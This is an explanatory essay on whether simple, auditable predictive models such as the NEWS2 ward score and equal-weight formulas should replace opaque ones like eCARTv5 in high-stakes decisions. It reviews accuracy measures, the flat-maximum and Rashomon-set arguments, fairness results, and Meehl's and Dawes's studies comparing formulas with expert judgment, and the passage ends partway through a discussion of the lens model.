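# When simple auditable models should replace opaque ones in high-stakes decisions

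## What makes a model simple, auditable or opaque

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a case into a forecast. Hospitals, courts, lenders and welfare offices use such models in high-stakes decisions, which seriously affect someone's health, liberty, money or livelihood. Some models fit on a card, and a person can calculate the forecast by hand. Others combine so many numbers that nobody can follow the calculation, or belong to companies that keep it secret. Since the 1950s researchers have argued over how much accuracy, if any, a decision-maker loses by choosing a simpler model.

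### One decision, made three ways

Hospital staff decide many times a day whether to call the emergency team to a patient on an ordinary ward. If they call too late, the patient may die or reach intensive care in worse condition. Calling too often means the team is busy elsewhere when someone needs it, and people start ignoring alarms.

An experienced nurse can decide by looking. The nurse sees that a patient is gray, short of breath and less talkative than at breakfast, and picks up the phone. Psychologists call this clinical prediction, whatever the field: a person combines the information by judgment, as a judge setting bail also does. In mechanical prediction a fixed rule does the combining, so the same inputs always give the same answer. (The psychologist Paul Meehl made the contrast famous in 1954, when he found that the rules usually did as well as the experts or better.)

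The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) is a mechanical rule for hospital wards that needs no computer. It gives 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements that nurses already make, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A patient with a total of 5 or more should get an urgent review, and at 7 or more, a team with critical care skills should come.

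The third way is a large learned model, whose numbers a computer has set by searching through past cases. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 901,491 hospital admissions to predict death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results, the time of day and recent trends, and calculates a new score from 0 to 100 whenever a new observation enters the patient's record. A doctor can't retrace how the model reached a particular score. The four inputs that mattered most were breathing rate, oxygen delivered, blood pressure and heart rate, all of which the paper chart covers in some form.

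In practice, people combine scores with judgment. The Royal College of Physicians lets a worried nurse escalate a patient's care whatever the total score, but a nurse who thinks the score is too high has to take the question to someone more senior.

### How a points score works

To build a score, someone has to choose the predictors, put them on a common scale, decide which direction is bad and how much each predictor should weigh, add everything up, and pick a cut-off. In symbols, the score is

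$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k,$$

where each x is a predictor on the common scale and each w its weight, and staff act when S reaches the cut-off.

The common scale matters because adding breaths per minute to degrees Celsius is meaningless. NEWS2 scores each measurement by its distance from the healthy range in either direction, so a pulse of 40 and a pulse of 131 both earn 3 points. The development group chose the weights by reviewing those in existing scores and adjusting them by clinical opinion, rather than using a fitting procedure. It relied more on statistics for the cut-offs, checking how often each one would trigger an alarm and how well the total scores predicted deaths in hospital.

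Here is an invented case, a man of 68 two days after bowel surgery, with the points from the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017):

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 per minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
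| **Total** | | **7** |

The total reaches 7, so the ward calls the emergency team. None of his readings is alarming alone, so a rule that waited for one extreme value would not have called anyone. But if his pulse had been 110, two beats a minute slower, he would have scored 6 and got an urgent visit from a ward doctor instead. Such a small difference can't matter that much medically. The jump is an artifact of how the chart divides pulse rates into bands, and anyone with the chart can quickly find it and object to it.

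Choosing the cut-off is a judgement that depends on how many people are free to respond and how bad a missed case is. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) applied the original NEWS, a close relative of NEWS2, to 362,926 hospital stays. A cut-off of 5 caught 52% of the readings taken within a day before a death or intensive care transfer, and roughly 1 alarm in 10 was right. A cut-off of 7 caught only 32% of those readings, but about 1 alarm in 5 was right.

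### From a sum to a neural network

The simplest model uses unit weighting, which puts every predictor on the same scale, gives each a plus or minus sign, and adds them with equal weights. The usual scale is the standard score, a reading's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. NEWS2 is close to this, but its weighting is not always equal. For example, new confusion goes straight from 0 to 3 points.

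Logistic regression keeps the sum but lets past data choose the weights. It then bends the total into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}},$$

so that a total of 0 means a 50% risk and a total of −2 means 12%.

A small decision tree uses a sequence of questions instead of a sum. Xu, Tam and colleagues (2015) proposed building a ward score this way in *Validation of an electronic early warning score using decision tree analysis*. A tree might start with whether the patient is breathing more than 24 times a minute, and use blood pressure only if the answer is yes. The effect of one reading can then depend on another, which isn't possible when points are simply added.

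An additive model adds up the contributions of its predictors, but uses a curve for each one instead of a fixed weight, so a reader can plot what every value of a predictor contributes. The common type is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns its curves from data. The standard NEWS2 chart is also an additive model, but a committee set its curves, which rise and fall in steps.

The next types of model are hard to read. Gradient-boosted trees add up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree, but not the sum. eCARTv5 is a gradient-boosted tree model. Gradient boosting was long the strongest standard method for tabular data, meaning rows and columns in which each column already has a meaning, such as age or income. A neural network computes layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to each result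 before passing it to the next layer. It can have anywhere from thousands to billions of weights. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained on many tables, that can make predictions on a new table without being fitted to it.

A simple model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, and that is a matter of degree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) separates models that a person could run by hand, such as small trees, from models whose parts make sense one at a time, such as logistic regression and the EBM. The distinction is useful because either kind can become too large to follow. An EBM with six curves is simple. With eighty, a person can still read each curve but probably can't follow the whole calculation.

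### Simple, published and auditable

A short formula can be secret, and lenders have reason to keep theirs so. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method for explaining individual decisions without revealing the formula. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income under 5,000. A rejected 19-year-old might be told that the reason was "income under 5,000 and age 20 or below". This is true, since the model refuses everyone who fits that description, but it hides the actual rule and may well lead the applicant to think that age mattered. The lender's staff can follow every step of such a model, but the people it affects can't check it.

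A published model can still be too complex for a reader to judge. If a company posted every weight of a neural network online, a reader who went through them one by one would learn almost nothing about whether the model's decision rule was sensible.

A model is auditable if an outsider can obtain its rule, inputs and outputs, and recompute any case. A published neural network may meet this test if the inputs are also available, because an outsider can rerun it and confirm that the hospital or lender used the model it claimed to use. This check is useful, but it doesn't show that the rule is good. Even a published formula fails the test if its inputs are lost. If a patient's chart went missing and only his risk score survived, nobody could discover that a nurse had misread his pulse.

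Inputs deserve more attention than they usually get. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin supposes that clerks mistype 1% of entries. If the errors are independent, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one, compared with 7% of forms for NEWS2, which has seven entries.

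Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. A model is opaque if, for either reason, outsiders cannot check it by reading it. The Epic Deterioration Index, a ward score from the medical records company Epic, is opaque because it is secret. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports its use in more than 100 US hospitals, yet according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic has not published the details of its structure, parameters or training. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether it is just a short weighted sum. eCARTv5 is opaque because it is both proprietary and complex.

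The two kinds of opacity, secrecy and complexity, need different remedies. An owner can end secrecy by publishing the model, but publishing doesn't make a complex model simpler. The usual response to complexity is a post-hoc explanation, in which a second method accounts for the model's output afterwards. Churpek and colleagues, who concede that their model is hard to interpret, want such methods to show clinicians what is driving a patient's score. Rudin objects that the explanation can't agree with the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model.

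### Ranking people and stating their risk

To compare any of these models one needs a measure of accuracy, and the common measures reward different things.

When the outcome is a quantity, researchers often report the correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If a model predicts hospital stays of 2, 4 and 6 days for three patients who actually stay 3, 3 and 9, the correlation is 0.87. Its square, 0.75, is the share of the variation in actual stays that a straight-line relation with the predictions accounts for. Doubling every prediction, to 4, 8 and 12 days, would leave the correlation at 0.87, but the hospital would then plan for far too many beds.

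For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two patients who deteriorated scored 7 and 4, and three who stayed stable scored 5, 2 and 1, there are six pairs to compare. The 7 is higher than all three stable patients' scores and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

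Edelson and colleagues found an AUC of 0.829 for NEWS, against 0.808 for Epic's index and 0.895 for eCARTv5. Churpek and colleagues got lower AUCs from 1.8 million admissions: 0.766 for NEWS, 0.775 for an older eCART built on logistic regression, and 0.834 for eCARTv5. (Both studies list an affiliation with AgileMD, the company behind eCART.) The NEWS chart was the same in both studies, but the patients differed, and one study drew a single reading at random from each stay while the other used every reading. An AUC therefore describes how a model performs in a particular setting. The whole gap between 0.775 and 0.834 shouldn't be credited to boosted trees, since the newer eCART also used trends and more recent data.

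AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but not its calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. Of the people a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. Suppose a model gives one group of 100 patients a 10% risk and another group of 100 a 30% risk, and 10 and 30 of them deteriorate. A second model that gives the same groups 20% and 60% has the same AUC because it ranks the patients in the same order, but its predicted risks are twice the actual ones. A hospital that acts on risks of 20% or more would act on 100 patients with the first model and all 200 with the second.

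*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated the risk. At the customary 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

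Both simple and complex models can be miscalibrated, meaning that their predicted risks don't match the observed rates. In live use, eCARTv5 matched the observed rates at low scores but understated the risk at high ones, where staff most need an accurate number. A NEWS2 total doesn't correspond to a stated risk until somebody uses data to assign one. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five scores in 50,645 patients and found that NEWS had the highest AUC but another score was better calibrated. Miscalibration can arise when a model moves from a hospital where the outcome is common to one where it is rarer. A simple first repair, suggested by Van Calster and colleagues, is to shift the constant in the formula, which raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk without changing the ranking.

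### The question in dispute

The dispute is over when a simple, auditable model should replace an opaque one in a high-stakes decision, given what each model can do and what outsiders can check about it.

Defenders of simple models argue that a readable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one on tabular data (Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth). They would use a simple model by default and ask anyone who wants an opaque one to show that it is needed.

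Defenders of opaque models argue that complex models detect real patterns that short formulas miss, and that people are harmed when their cases are missed. They would let outsiders judge a model by testing its results on many cases, whether or not anyone can read it.

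## Mathematical results on why rough weights work

A committee chose the NEWS2 weights largely by clinical opinion, and a score with unit weighting gives every input the same weight. Such scores usually predict almost as well as a formula whose weights a computer has fitted to past cases, and for weighted sums a few lines of algebra show why.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Suppose that breathing rate correlates 0.4 with the number of days a patient will need in intensive care, and temperature correlates 0.2. Both readings are standard scores, so each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated with each other. If breathing rate gets the weight $w_1$ and temperature the weight $w_2$, the total correlates with the outcome at

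$$r = \frac{0.4\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}.$$

The numerator is the total's covariance with the standardized outcome, and the denominator is the total's standard deviation. Doubling both weights leaves r unchanged, so only their ratio matters. r is highest when that ratio is 2 to 1, the same as the ratio of the two correlations.

| Weight on breathing rate | Weight on temperature | Correlation with the outcome |
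|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.424 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.358 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.141 |

Equal weights retain 95% of the best correlation, and weights assigned in exactly the reverse order still retain 80%. But giving temperature's weight the wrong sign reduces the correlation by more than two thirds.

We can draw the two weights as an arrow, with $w_1$ running across and $w_2$ running up. The correlation is then 0.447 times the cosine of the angle between this arrow and the best one. Cosines fall slowly at first, so the correlation drops by only 1.5% when the arrow is 10 degrees off and by 5% when it is 18 degrees off. In this example, temperature's weight could be anywhere from 15% to 99% of breathing rate's, and the score would lose no more than 5% of its correlation. The flat maximum is the name for this pattern, in which weights well away from the best ones often predict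 almost as well.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compares two weighted totals without reference to an outcome. If X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 (their covariance is 4 and each total has a variance of 5), although they reflect opposite opinions about which variable matters more. If X + 2Y were the best total for predicting an outcome, 2X + Y would correlate with that outcome exactly 80% as strongly, as the backward weights do in the table.

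When predictors correlate positively, as a sick patient's readings often do, the weights matter even less. If X and Y correlate 0.5, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.93. Dawes credits the general result to Wilks, who published it in 1938 for positively correlated predictors. The result weakens as predictors are added, because the worst-case correlation between the equally weighted total and the best one falls. It can fail when predictors correlate negatively. If X and Y correlate −0.8, the same two totals are uncorrelated. Selection can produce negative correlations. For example, when a university admits students on grades plus test scores, those admitted with poor grades tend to have high scores.

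Dawes also proves that equal weights beat the average randomly weighted model, provided that the random weights have the right signs. Take M standardized predictors that all correlate positively with the outcome. Their sum correlates with it at

$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_M}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\,\bar r}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation among the predictors. If the predictors were all copies of one another, $\bar r$ would be 1, the bottom would equal M, and the sum would do no better than the average predictor. In reality $\bar r$ is below 1, so the bottom is smaller and the sum does better. The same reasoning works when the things being added are whole models. Averaging a great many randomly weighted models gives equal weights, because chance favors no predictor over another. In the ward example, the 2-to-1 and 1-to-2 models have an average correlation of 0.402, while their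 sum, which has equal weights, gets 0.424. A lucky random model can still win, as the 2-to-1 model does.

### How many cases fitted weights need

So far the best weights have been known. In practice a computer estimates them from a sample, so they contain random error. In the ward example, each fitted weight has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.8/n}$, where n is the number of patients and 0.8 is the share of variation that the two readings leave unexplained. With 20 patients the standard error is 0.2, as large as temperature's best weight, so roughly one sample in six gives temperature the wrong sign.

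An approximate calculation gives the fitted weights' average correlation on new patients:

| Patients in the sample | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The fitted weights start to predict better than equal weights at a little over 40 patients, or about 20 per predictor. Dawes gives a similar figure, writing that a sample may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights beat equal ones on new data. He cites several computer simulations and an analytic treatment by Einhorn and Hogarth (1975). The exact number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors correlate.

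Equal weights have no sampling error, because nobody estimates them, and they can't reverse the true order of importance of two predictors. Fitted weights have sampling error and can reverse that order, especially when the predictors are correlated. If two predictors correlate 0.7, the error variance of their fitted weights is roughly double what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The choice of weights also matters least when predictors are highly correlated.

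These results do little to help simple models when data are plentiful. eCARTv5 had more than 9,000 admissions for each of its 97 inputs. The flat maximum still holds at that sample size, but sampling error is no longer a reason to prefer equal weights.

### Outcomes that no weighted sum can predict

The algebra assumes that someone has picked predictors that matter and knows which direction is bad for each. Dawes adds that the predictors should be "conditionally monotone", meaning that a higher value of each one points to a higher outcome whatever the values of the others, though the relation needn't be a straight line. Raw pulse fails this condition because very slow and very fast are both dangerous, but NEWS2 meets it by scoring how far the pulse is from the healthy range. Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing and coding predictors but bad at adding them up.

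When the condition fails badly, weights are no help at all. Suppose (to simplify the biology a great deal) that a graft survives if donor and patient both have a certain marker or both lack it, and fails otherwise. Code having the marker as 1, lacking it as −1, survival as 1 and failure as −1. The outcome is then the product of the two markers:

| Donor's marker | Patient's marker | Graft |
|---|---|---|
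| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

If all four combinations are equally common, half the grafts survive whichever marker the donor has, and the same goes for the patient's. The covariance of any weighted sum with the outcome is

$$E[(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)\,x_1x_2] = w_1E[x_2] + w_2E[x_1] = 0,$$

because each square is 1 and each marker averages 0. So every weighted sum has a correlation of zero, with a thousand cases or a billion. An additive model fails too, since it never looks at the two columns together. A gradient-boosted model could learn the pattern, but so could a tree with two levels of questions, and a clinician who knew about matching could add a column for "same marker" and go back to a points score. The example counts against weighted sums on badly coded data, and only partly against simple models.

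Many interactions are much milder. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when two risk factors are both present, and each factor is independently present in half the patients. The number of factors present has a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, and a cut-off of 2 predicts it perfectly. Dawes reports an experiment in which the true values were the sum of the pairwise products of three features, and equal weights still reached a correlation of 0.97.

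### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

The flat maximum concerns changes to the weights within one kind of model, but a boosted-tree model differs from a points score in much more than its weights. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often have about the same error on the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

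To define the Rashomon set, take a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees with up to four levels of questions. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the error of model f on the data and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest error. For a tolerance θ,

$$\hat R(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \,\}.$$

If the best tree is wrong 20% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class that is wrong at most 21% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set. In the ward example, if we accept losing up to 5% of the correlation, about 10% of all directions for the arrow qualify, or 40% of those with both signs right.

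*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that when many models perform nearly as well as the best one, at least one of them is probably simple. One theorem assumes 100,000 complex models and a smaller class of simpler models drawn from them at random. If at least 1% of the complex models are nearly as good as the best, the best model in a simple class of 526 has at least a 99% chance of coming close to the best complex one, apart from sampling error. If only 0.1% are that good, the simple class needs 5,156 models for the same guarantee.

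Simple models aren't a random draw from the larger class, though, as the paper acknowledges. Points scores might all be clustered in one part of that class, far from any accurate model. The theorem also depends on each model's error in the whole population, which nobody can measure.

Another of their theorems does not rely on the random draw. It assumes that small changes in a model's predictions make only small changes in its error, and that every good complex model has a simple one close to it. The set then contains simple models, and larger sets contain more of them. But this result depends mostly on the closeness assumption. If a simple model makes nearly the same predictions as the best complex one, it must have nearly the same error, whatever the size of the set. The two sides disagree about whether a points score gets that close to a boosted-tree model.

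The remaining evidence is empirical. On all 52 datasets that Semenova and colleagues took from a public repository, making the models more complex reduced the error at first, then barely changed it while the Rashomon ratio shrank. Where the Rashomon set was large, different algorithms tended to perform similarly, and some simple models were accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from this work. If several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression, perform about equally well, a search for a simple model is probably worth the effort. The rule is easy to follow, but it rests on a correlation.

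Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people can disagree about as many as 60%, if they are wrong about different people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this problem in predictions of reoffending, where a defendant's result may depend on which of many equally accurate models a court adopted. Listing all of those models to check whether it does is generally intractable. A large set of equally accurate models is therefore a good reason to pick a readable one, but also a reason to doubt any one model's prediction about a particular person.

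Publishing more of the Rashomon set would show where the models disagree, but Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that it would also help an attacker reconstruct the training data. A single small tree reveals little about the people in that data, but each further tree reveals more. They also prove that short rule lists are fragile, because changing a few entries can flip many of the predictions. An institution with a varied set of models in reserve can respond by switching to another that is just as accurate.

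### How noise makes room for simple models

Large Rashomon sets are common in data about people, and Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this to chance in the outcomes. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether a job comes up, which nobody can look up in advance. They describe a path of four steps, with different support for each:

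| Step | Proved | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's errors more variable | For randomly flipped outcomes, including flips that are likelier for some people | |
| Models then do worse on new cases than on old ones | An upper limit on the gap rises with the variability | The gap grew with noise on four datasets |
| The analyst notices and picks a simpler class | | Cross-validation (testing on held-out cases) chose shallower trees as noise rose |
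| A larger share of the simpler class is nearly optimal | For full decision trees, under assumptions about their leaves and about useless predictors | The share was larger in simpler classes on 19 datasets |

They also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of near-best trees generally went up. They say the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments.

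Rough weights work partly because random noise in the outcomes shrinks the gap between models' error rates. If chance flips a share ρ of yes-or-no outcomes, a model with error e ends up with error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. For example, if two models are wrong 10% and 15% of the time, flipping 20% of the outcomes raises their error rates to 26% and 29%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so both models are now acceptable if the tolerance is 3 points above the lower error rate.

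The better model has lost some of its advantage if the flips are real chance events in people's lives. If they are clerical errors, it is still 5 points better at predicting what actually happened, but the errors in the records hide some of that lead and make a simple model look more competitive than it is.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends the argument to data from a complicated process, where noise would still force the analyst to simplify the model to avoid overfitting (fitting the accidents of the sample). That seems right for a limited sample, but the gap between a model's performance on old and new cases shrinks as cases accumulate. With a million cases, an analyst may be able to keep the complicated model despite the noise.

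Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy problems. Large neural networks dominate tasks such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, because there is little noise in the right answer. Rudin also concedes that plain linear models are often too simple. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a single weight on age can't reproduce. She mostly proposes additive models with few predictors and small trees that a computer has optimized as a whole. Using the Rashomon argument to defend equal weights therefore goes further than she does.

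### The statistical price of a simple model

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) avoids arguing over what interpretability is and treats the demand for it as a rule that the computer may choose only from models someone has judged interpretable. The chosen model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any permitted model could reach, and estimation error is the extra error from choosing with a limited sample. Restricting the choice can never reduce approximation error, but it may reduce estimation error, because there are fewer poor models that could look good on the sample by chance.

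In the ward example, equal weights lower the correlation by 0.023, all of it from approximation. Fitted weights lower it only through estimation error, by about 0.055 with 20 patients and 0.004 with 200. Equal weights therefore do better than fitted weights in the small sample and slightly worse in the large one.

Dziugaite and colleagues show that, in general, requiring a model to be interpretable can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it. With enough data, interpretable models lose their advantage in estimation error, while any gap in approximation error remains. This is the best theoretical argument for complex models. It is compatible with the Rashomon argument, which is that the gap is usually tiny on noisy tabular data. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. A hospital can't determine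 from theory alone whether this is true of its own data.

Requiring a readable rule can also make an accurate one harder to compute. Consider rules that approve a case if it meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find an accurate rule of this form, even when one exists. Allowing a much longer and less readable form makes the problem tractable, though it requires more data. The hardness result describes the worst case, and Rudin reports that computers now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

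### When simplifying costs accuracy and fairness together

People often accept some loss of accuracy because they expect a simple rule to be fairer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain conditions simplifying a rule makes it both less accurate and less fair.

Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. The numbers here are invented. Of 100 applicants with good grades, 80 come from an advantaged group, and 60 of those have strong essays. The other 20 come from a disadvantaged group, which went to poorer schools, and only 5 of them have strong essays. A strong essay means the same thing whoever wrote it. The college has 10 places and draws lots among applicants it can't tell apart.

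| How the college fills 10 places | Expected strong essays | Expected disadvantaged students |
|---|---|---|
| Essays unread, lottery among all 100 | 6.5 | 2 |
| The 5 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then a lottery among the rest | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Lottery among all strong essays | 10 | 0.8 |
| Essays unread, lottery among advantaged applicants only | 7.5 | 0 |

The simple rule groups good and weak essays together, so the 5 disadvantaged applicants who wrote strong ones get no credit for them. Admitting these applicants first raises both the quality of the class and the number of disadvantaged students in it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule in their model can be improved in this way. The new rule is at least as good in both respects for any number of places, and better in both for some number of places.

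Their other theorem is about the incentive to consider an applicant's group. A college that reads essays learns nothing more from knowing the group. If it stops reading them, group helps predict what the essay would have shown, so a college that cares only about quality will do better by favoring the advantaged, as in the last line of the table.

The proof assumes that true merit depends only on the recorded features, and that the advantaged group makes up a larger share of applicants at each higher level of merit. It isn't enough for the disadvantaged group to have lower merit on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which that group has the lower average but more of the very best applicants, and a simple rule can't be improved in both respects.

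This result supports opaque models less than the title suggests. The improved rule treats two applicants with identical records differently because of their group, which the law may forbid. Reading everyone's essay, the more obvious way to add complexity, gives the best class in the table but cuts the number of disadvantaged students from 2 to fewer than 1. The theorem also covers some complicated models. A wider version applies to any rule that ignores group and gives the same score to applicants of different merit, as a boosted-tree model with no column for essays does.

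The theorems don't quantify the loss, which could be trivial. They also assume that each applicant's true merit is known, but a real college has to use data on past students to estimate how much an essay matters, and the estimate may be poor if there are few past students.

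## Studies comparing formulas with expert judgment

To find out whether a formula predicts better than an experienced person who has read the whole file, researchers have to try both on real cases. Algebra can compare one formula with another, but it can't show how well people judge.

In the standard design, an expert and a formula get the same information about the same people, and each makes a prediction for every person. The researcher later compares both sets of predictions with what happened. Small departures from this design can determine which does better. Experts will look better than they are if they may skip the hard cases, and so will a formula if the researcher tests it on the same cases used to set its weights. An expert who has more information than the formula may predict better because of the extra information rather than better judgment. If the formula still predicts better,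 that is stronger evidence in its favor than a win with equal information.

### The studies Meehl collected in 1954

Meehl's book reviewed about 20 such comparisons. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. (Meehl had given one study to the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.)

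In the earliest of these studies, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess examined 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each, such as type of crime, age and number of previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

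In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin asked college counselors to predict students' first-year grades and compared their predictions with those of a formula. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had the same information, plus other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's home and interests, and an interview. They predicted women's grades as well as the formula did. For men, the formula accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades than the counselors' predictions did.

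A 1941 study by Wittman used a 30-item scale, weighted by judgment, to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Across five grades of outcome, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients. The psychiatric staff were right for 45%, even though the hospital's therapy staff also graded the outcomes, which probably helped them. Many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatric impressions, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral". Meehl's question was therefore who should combine the evidence once it has been collected, not whether test scores are better evidence than a clinician's impressions.

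### Dawes's five comparisons

Dawes set out five comparisons in one table, using the correlation between predictions and outcomes:

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois graduate students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
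| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Each figure in the random-weights column is an average over 10,000 sets of weights, all with the right sign. Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. Fitted weights did best for the psychiatric patients, with 78 cases for each of the 11 predictors, but slightly worse than equal weights for the Illinois grades, with only 9 cases per predictor.

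The evidence is more limited than the five rows suggest. Both rows on grades use the same 90 people, and the judges for those rows were graduate students rather than admissions officers. The task with ellipses was artificial.

The Oregon admissions study comes closest to a real high-stakes decision. In spring 1969, the university's psychology faculty rated 111 students the department had admitted between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, while an equally weighted sum of each student's entrance test score, college grades and college's selectivity correlated 0.48.

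But the committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, so the committee might have predicted as well as the formula. The study also has no outcomes for rejected applicants. The admitted students had presumably all received fairly high ratings, and such a narrow range weakens the correlation between ratings and outcomes. Selection narrows the range of test scores and grades too, but probably by less, since the committee chose on its own ratings. The true difference between the committee and the formula may well be smaller than the gap between 0.19 and 0.48.

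The formula's predictions correlated about 0.4 with later ratings, and the committee's about 0.2. A dean who heard this replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that accounting for 16% of the variation is better than accounting for 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the other 84% was predictable. The people being rated were bright and about 20 years old, and their careers would depend partly on luck.

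### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Researchers built the "models of the judges" in Dawes's table by fitting weighted sums to imitate experts' past predictions, without using any outcome data. These then made predictions in the experts' place. In all five comparisons, the models predicted better than the experts they imitated.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, explain this with the lens model, which splits a judge's predictions into the part that a weighted sum can imitate and the part left over. The judge's correlation with the outcome is

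$$r_{\text{judge}} = r_{\text{model}}\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

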